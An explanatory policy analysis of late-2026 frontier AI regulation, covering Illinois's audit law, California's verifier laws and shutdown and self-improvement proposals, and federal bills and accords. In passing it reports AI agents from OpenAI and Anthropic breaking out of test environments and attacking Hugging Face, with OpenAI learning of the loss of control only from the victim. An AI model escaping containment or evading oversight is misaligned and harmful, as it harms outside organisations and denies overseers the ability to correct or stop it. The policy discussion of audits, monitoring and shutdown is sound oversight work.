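| Step | Type | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit in Illinois | Verification | Law, from 1 January 2028 |
| California's SB 813, on organisations that assess AI safety | Verification | Law, with application criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
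| California's AB 1405, on AI auditors | Verification | Law, not yet fully in operation |
| Reports of more kinds of incident in California | Disclosure | Proposal |
| Independent testing throughout a model's life in California | Verification | Proposal |
| Safety standards set by California | Substantive | Proposal |
| Emergency shutdown in California | Substantive | Proposal |
| Limits in California on AI that builds its own successors | Substantive | Proposal |
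| Federal FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and verification, with a partly substantive test | Proposal |
| Federal access to models before release | Disclosure to government | Voluntary |
| President Trump's accord with AI companies | Verification, on the little that is public | Voluntary |

### What the Illinois audit checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit requirement as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

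The audit in the Illinois act covers only the section that requires companies to publish and follow a framework, report on new models and summarise risks from internal use, and that bans misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor apparently doesn't have to check whether the company reported its incidents. This is odd, because Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires audits of incident reporting too.

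The audit tests whether a developer kept its promises, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test how well each model can help a novice make a pathogen, and to restrict the model to approved customers if it scores above 60%. The auditor can check that staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and applied the restriction, but doesn't have to judge whether the test is any good or whether 60% is too high. If the developer had promised only "appropriate testing", almost any test would meet that commitment.

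*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" and argues that it will serve its purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks. The audit could instead make frameworks vaguer, because a company that expects an auditor to check every promise has one more reason to make vague promises. A clean audit of a vague framework could then give people false reassurance.

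The audit still goes beyond SB 53 by requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the framework. Edelman's research on civil rights law suggests that such power helps determine whether compliance changes anything or is only symbolic.

The auditor also sees the unredacted versions of what the company publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. This access would help in cases like Anthropic's August 2026 statement on how much AI had sped up its research, which was much vaguer than the company's private estimate. An Illinois auditor could compare the two and would have to consider whether the public statement was misleading.

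The company has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the company redact that version too. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full report on request, according to LegiPlex. But the Illinois act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit.

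An unfavourable audit carries no penalty in itself, but breaking the framework does, and the audit report could give the attorney general evidence of a breach that would otherwise be hard to get. Illinois can also fine a company that fails to have the audit done. The act sets no date for finishing the first audit, so the first published report may not appear until well after January 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then.

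### Independence, expertise and agreed tests

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

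Illinois's arrangement is closer to the one that failed in Gujarat, because the developer selects and pays the auditor. The act forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other, bars payment that depends on the result, and requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and the act does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor or expressly stop the auditor from selling it other services. The legislature could copy the Gujarat experiment by having the state assign auditors and pay them out of the fees that large developers will owe the state starting in January 2027.

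Industry groups instead argued mainly that hardly anyone is qualified to do the audits. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls the audit an "impossible compliance burden" because there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for it. *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026), from CCIA, another technology trade association, adds that nobody licenses or oversees such auditors. The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but does not specify who decides whether an auditor meets this requirement.

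The NYU Stern Center replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to enter the field. A rough calculation partly supports this reply. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Repeating it at ten developers would take 275 person-weeks, or about six people working for a year. A full audit would cover many more subjects, so the country might need several dozen specialists. Finding that many may be possible, although the developers will be trying to hire the same people.

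The lack of agreed tests is a weaker objection to the Illinois audit than the trade associations suggest. Even without a scientific consensus on how to measure biological risk, an auditor can check whether a company ran the test it promised to run. The objection is much stronger against laws that would have an outsider decide whether a model is safe enough, because two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and neither could prove the other wrong.

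### SB 813 and AB 1405

California started with auditors in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 813 creates a process for the state to certify "independent verification organisations" with the technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

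An earlier version of SB 813 distinguished more clearly between the two kinds of checker. According to California Assembly staff, a new state commission would have written minimum standards, based on legal requirements, and advanced standards, based on emerging best practice. Ordinary auditors would have checked compliance with the minimum standards. Verification organisations, which the staff called "super-auditors", could have judged whether a model went well beyond them. The final law gives the commission's work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

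Both laws address the trade associations' complaint that nobody certifies or supervises AI auditors. They could also help Illinois, where auditors could easily show their competence by citing California's approval, although Illinois doesn't require that approval.

But the laws provide verifiers without requiring frontier developers to use them. The governor has since asked officials whether the state should add that requirement. Until it does, careful companies may volunteer for verification while less careful ones decline, as happened with disclosure under the White House commitments of 2023.

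### The governor's four questions

Newsom signed Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 for another set of tasks, apparently the auditor register. It also asked the agency to report by 16 November 2026 on whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

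- **On-site verifiers:** large frontier developers would have verification organisations working inside their laboratories, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations.
- **Verified reports:** an independent body would check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to produce.
- **A "kill switch":** developers would need a way to shut down a frontier model, and a verification organisation would keep checking that it worked.
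- **Wider incident reports:** the definition of a critical safety incident would include a range of losses of control, such as those that large developers had recently reported.

Newsom had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years before issuing the order, and *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, with support from several other industry leaders. In the order, Newsom also mentioned apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

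On-site verifiers could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. An auditor who arrives months after a test has to rely on the records, while a verifier in the building could ask why hundreds of agents were running over a weekend. But verifiers who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the company does. Bank regulators have the same problem with examiners stationed inside large banks, and one common remedy is to rotate them.

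Verified reports have a different weakness. The order suggested that a verification organisation would also decide whether the standards it used were adequate. If a developer could choose among several organisations, it might pick the one with the easiest standards. In November, the agency responded that the state should set the standards.

### The November recommendations

The Governor of California published the agency's recommendations on 18 November 2026. Four outside experts advised on them: Rob Reich of Stanford, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, and two former White House officials, Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson. The recommendations have no legal force, and most would need a new law.

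#### Standards and wider reporting

The agency recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification while training, developing and deploying a model. The recommendation is the most direct answer yet to the procedural objection, because a developer could no longer satisfy the law by writing a weak framework and following it.

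The state would then have to decide what the minimum is, the problem that led California to prefer disclosure. Nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the state could not enforce a limit on that probability. But it could set standards that don't depend on such a number, such as requiring companies to isolate tests of hacking ability from the internet and have somebody watch the tests as they run. The attack on Hugging Face showed what can happen without effective isolation, so such a rule would no longer be premature.

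It is less clear who would have to comply. The governor's office referred to "all AI companies", while SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Applying the standards to every frontier developer would cover well-funded start-ups that can avoid most of SB 53 because they have few customers. Applying them to literally all AI companies would also burden those whose products pose no catastrophic risk.

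The agency also recommended expanding incident reporting. This would only require disclosure, but it may be the easiest proposal to adopt, since the legislature could do much of it by removing the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury.

#### Emergency shutdown

Companies would need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down a dangerous model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 53 has no emergency mechanism, which is one of ARI's main criticisms of the law.

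A shutdown power works only on copies of a model that the developer controls. Shutting down a model on the developer's own computers also stops the agents that depend on it, wherever they are operating. Shutdown would not stop copies made from stolen weights or copies that people had downloaded after an open release. A legislature that relied heavily on shutdown would therefore have to give more attention to security and open release.

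Shutdown powers are also useful only if somebody knows there is an emergency. OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, so even a perfect shutdown switch would have made no difference during that attack. Shutdown powers can therefore supplement monitoring and fast incident reports but cannot replace them.

A mistaken shutdown order could itself cause harm. If hospitals, banks and emergency services all relied on one model, turning it off without warning might endanger people who had nothing to do with the original problem. The law would need to specify how much evidence officials must have, who can overrule them, and whether they could stop one dangerous use while leaving the rest running. The decision is much easier for a model still in testing because few outsiders depend on it.

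#### Limits on AI that builds AI

The last proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The agency recommended that companies disclose more about automated AI research and that the state gain the power to cap the development and use of such systems.

This would be a substantive duty aimed largely at the speed of AI progress, an upstream condition. Faster progress gives testers and governments less time to react to every hazard, from pathogens to cyberattacks, so it is a cross-cutting risk factor much like the pace of development, which is on the official lists. The governor's summary does not use the term "cross-cutting risk factor," so the connection is an inference.

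A cap would be hard to write. If it applied only to research "without human input", a company could have one employee approve each stage and claim that the rule did not apply. If it limited how much AI may speed up research, regulators would need to measure the speed-up, and METR's estimate for Anthropic had a wide margin of error. A company accused of exceeding the limit could reasonably argue that nobody knew whether it had. A limit on specific activities, such as letting agents start large training runs without approval, would be easier to check, though companies might find ways around it.

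California has some leverage because, by the governor's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. It has less control over what those companies do elsewhere. A cap that applied only in California might move the riskiest research to another state or country, so the case for national or international rules is stronger for caps than for incident reports.

### Who wants stronger rules, and why

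Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the recommendations depend largely on his successor. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation. He said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". But he called the recommendations a starting point, so he is more clearly committed to verification than to a shutdown power or a cap.

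Safety advocates were enthusiastic about the plan. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project urged Newsom and the legislature to act at once. AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wanted the governor to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. He also described the plan as including a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is stronger than the governor's "power to cap". The governor's office collected many of these reactions, so they are not a fair sample of expert opinion.

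OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. In August 2026, about a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. One suspicion is that the company wants rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. If complying with a stricter law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 1% for one that earns $500 million. A company that had to improve its safeguards after a public failure may also want its rivals to bear the same expense.

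Other motives fit the facts just as well. OpenAI had good reason to expect new rules after the attack, and supporting them early gave it a chance to influence them and repair its reputation. It may also have been sincere, since a company that fears losing customers if it slows down alone benefits from a rule that slows everyone. Legislators can reduce the risk of unfair burdens without knowing which motive was strongest, by putting the most expensive duties on the largest companies, which would include OpenAI.

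The industry is divided over the Illinois act. OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it, while NetChoice and CCIA fought it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. NetChoice complained about undefined terms. One of its examples, "meaningful human oversight", is in the final definition of catastrophic risk and is unclear. Another, "unreasonable catastrophic risk", does not appear in the act as passed. The trade associations persuaded few legislators. The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the Republican leaders of both chambers were among its sponsors.

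### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override many of these state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to discourage the states without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly passing such laws six months later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to overturn one.

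When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) had been working on bills that borrow heavily from the states.

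Their first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In return, according to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks and risk reports, and federally certified verification organisations would audit whether they met these transparency requirements. If such a law took effect in early 2027 and covered the Illinois act, the override would last until early 2030, and the state could lose the first two years of its audits, though a federal audit would fill some of that gap.

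The FRONTIER Act, from July, is more demanding. Its text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier AI framework in the same words as California and Illinois, but the bill sorts developers differently. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
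| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a published framework, registration and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Counting spending as well as revenue would cover many of the well-funded start-ups that the state laws largely miss. The top tier would include roughly five companies, so the heaviest costs would fall on those best able to pay them.

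The verifier's task in the top tier goes further than the Illinois audit. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifier would assess whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophic risk. The lack of agreed tests would matter most for this substantive judgment. The bill also allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 1% of daily revenue, but the total would keep growing until the company complied.

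The FRONTIER Act would let states keep regulating how companies deploy AI, but apparently not how they develop it. Illinois's audits and California's proposed cap on self-improvement largely concern development, so they would be at risk. The federal bill might still be a good trade for people who want verification, because it would apply nationwide and its licensed verifiers would assess safety itself.

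#### The administration's voluntary alternative

Trump has preferred agreements with the companies. One federal framework asks developers to share powerful new models with the government before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order behind it made the arrangement voluntary and allowed access up to 30 days before release, as Axios' *AI+ Government* explains. The order also called for a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, and it gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that had been testing models for safety. Early access could give the government time to prepare for a dangerous model, but outsiders will learn little from classified tests, and companies can decline to take part.

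On 29 September 2026, Trump announced that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord to "self-police" AI, with internal and external reviews (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text had not been released that day, and *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted questions about how the accord would be enforced. External reviews could be valuable, depending on who conducts them, what the reviewers can see and whether they can publish their findings. The White House commitments of 2023 were also voluntary, and companies' published record of keeping them was patchy.

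By mid-November 2026 neither House proposal had become law, and the federal accord had not replaced the state laws, so those laws remained in force. Newsom was still calling on Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.
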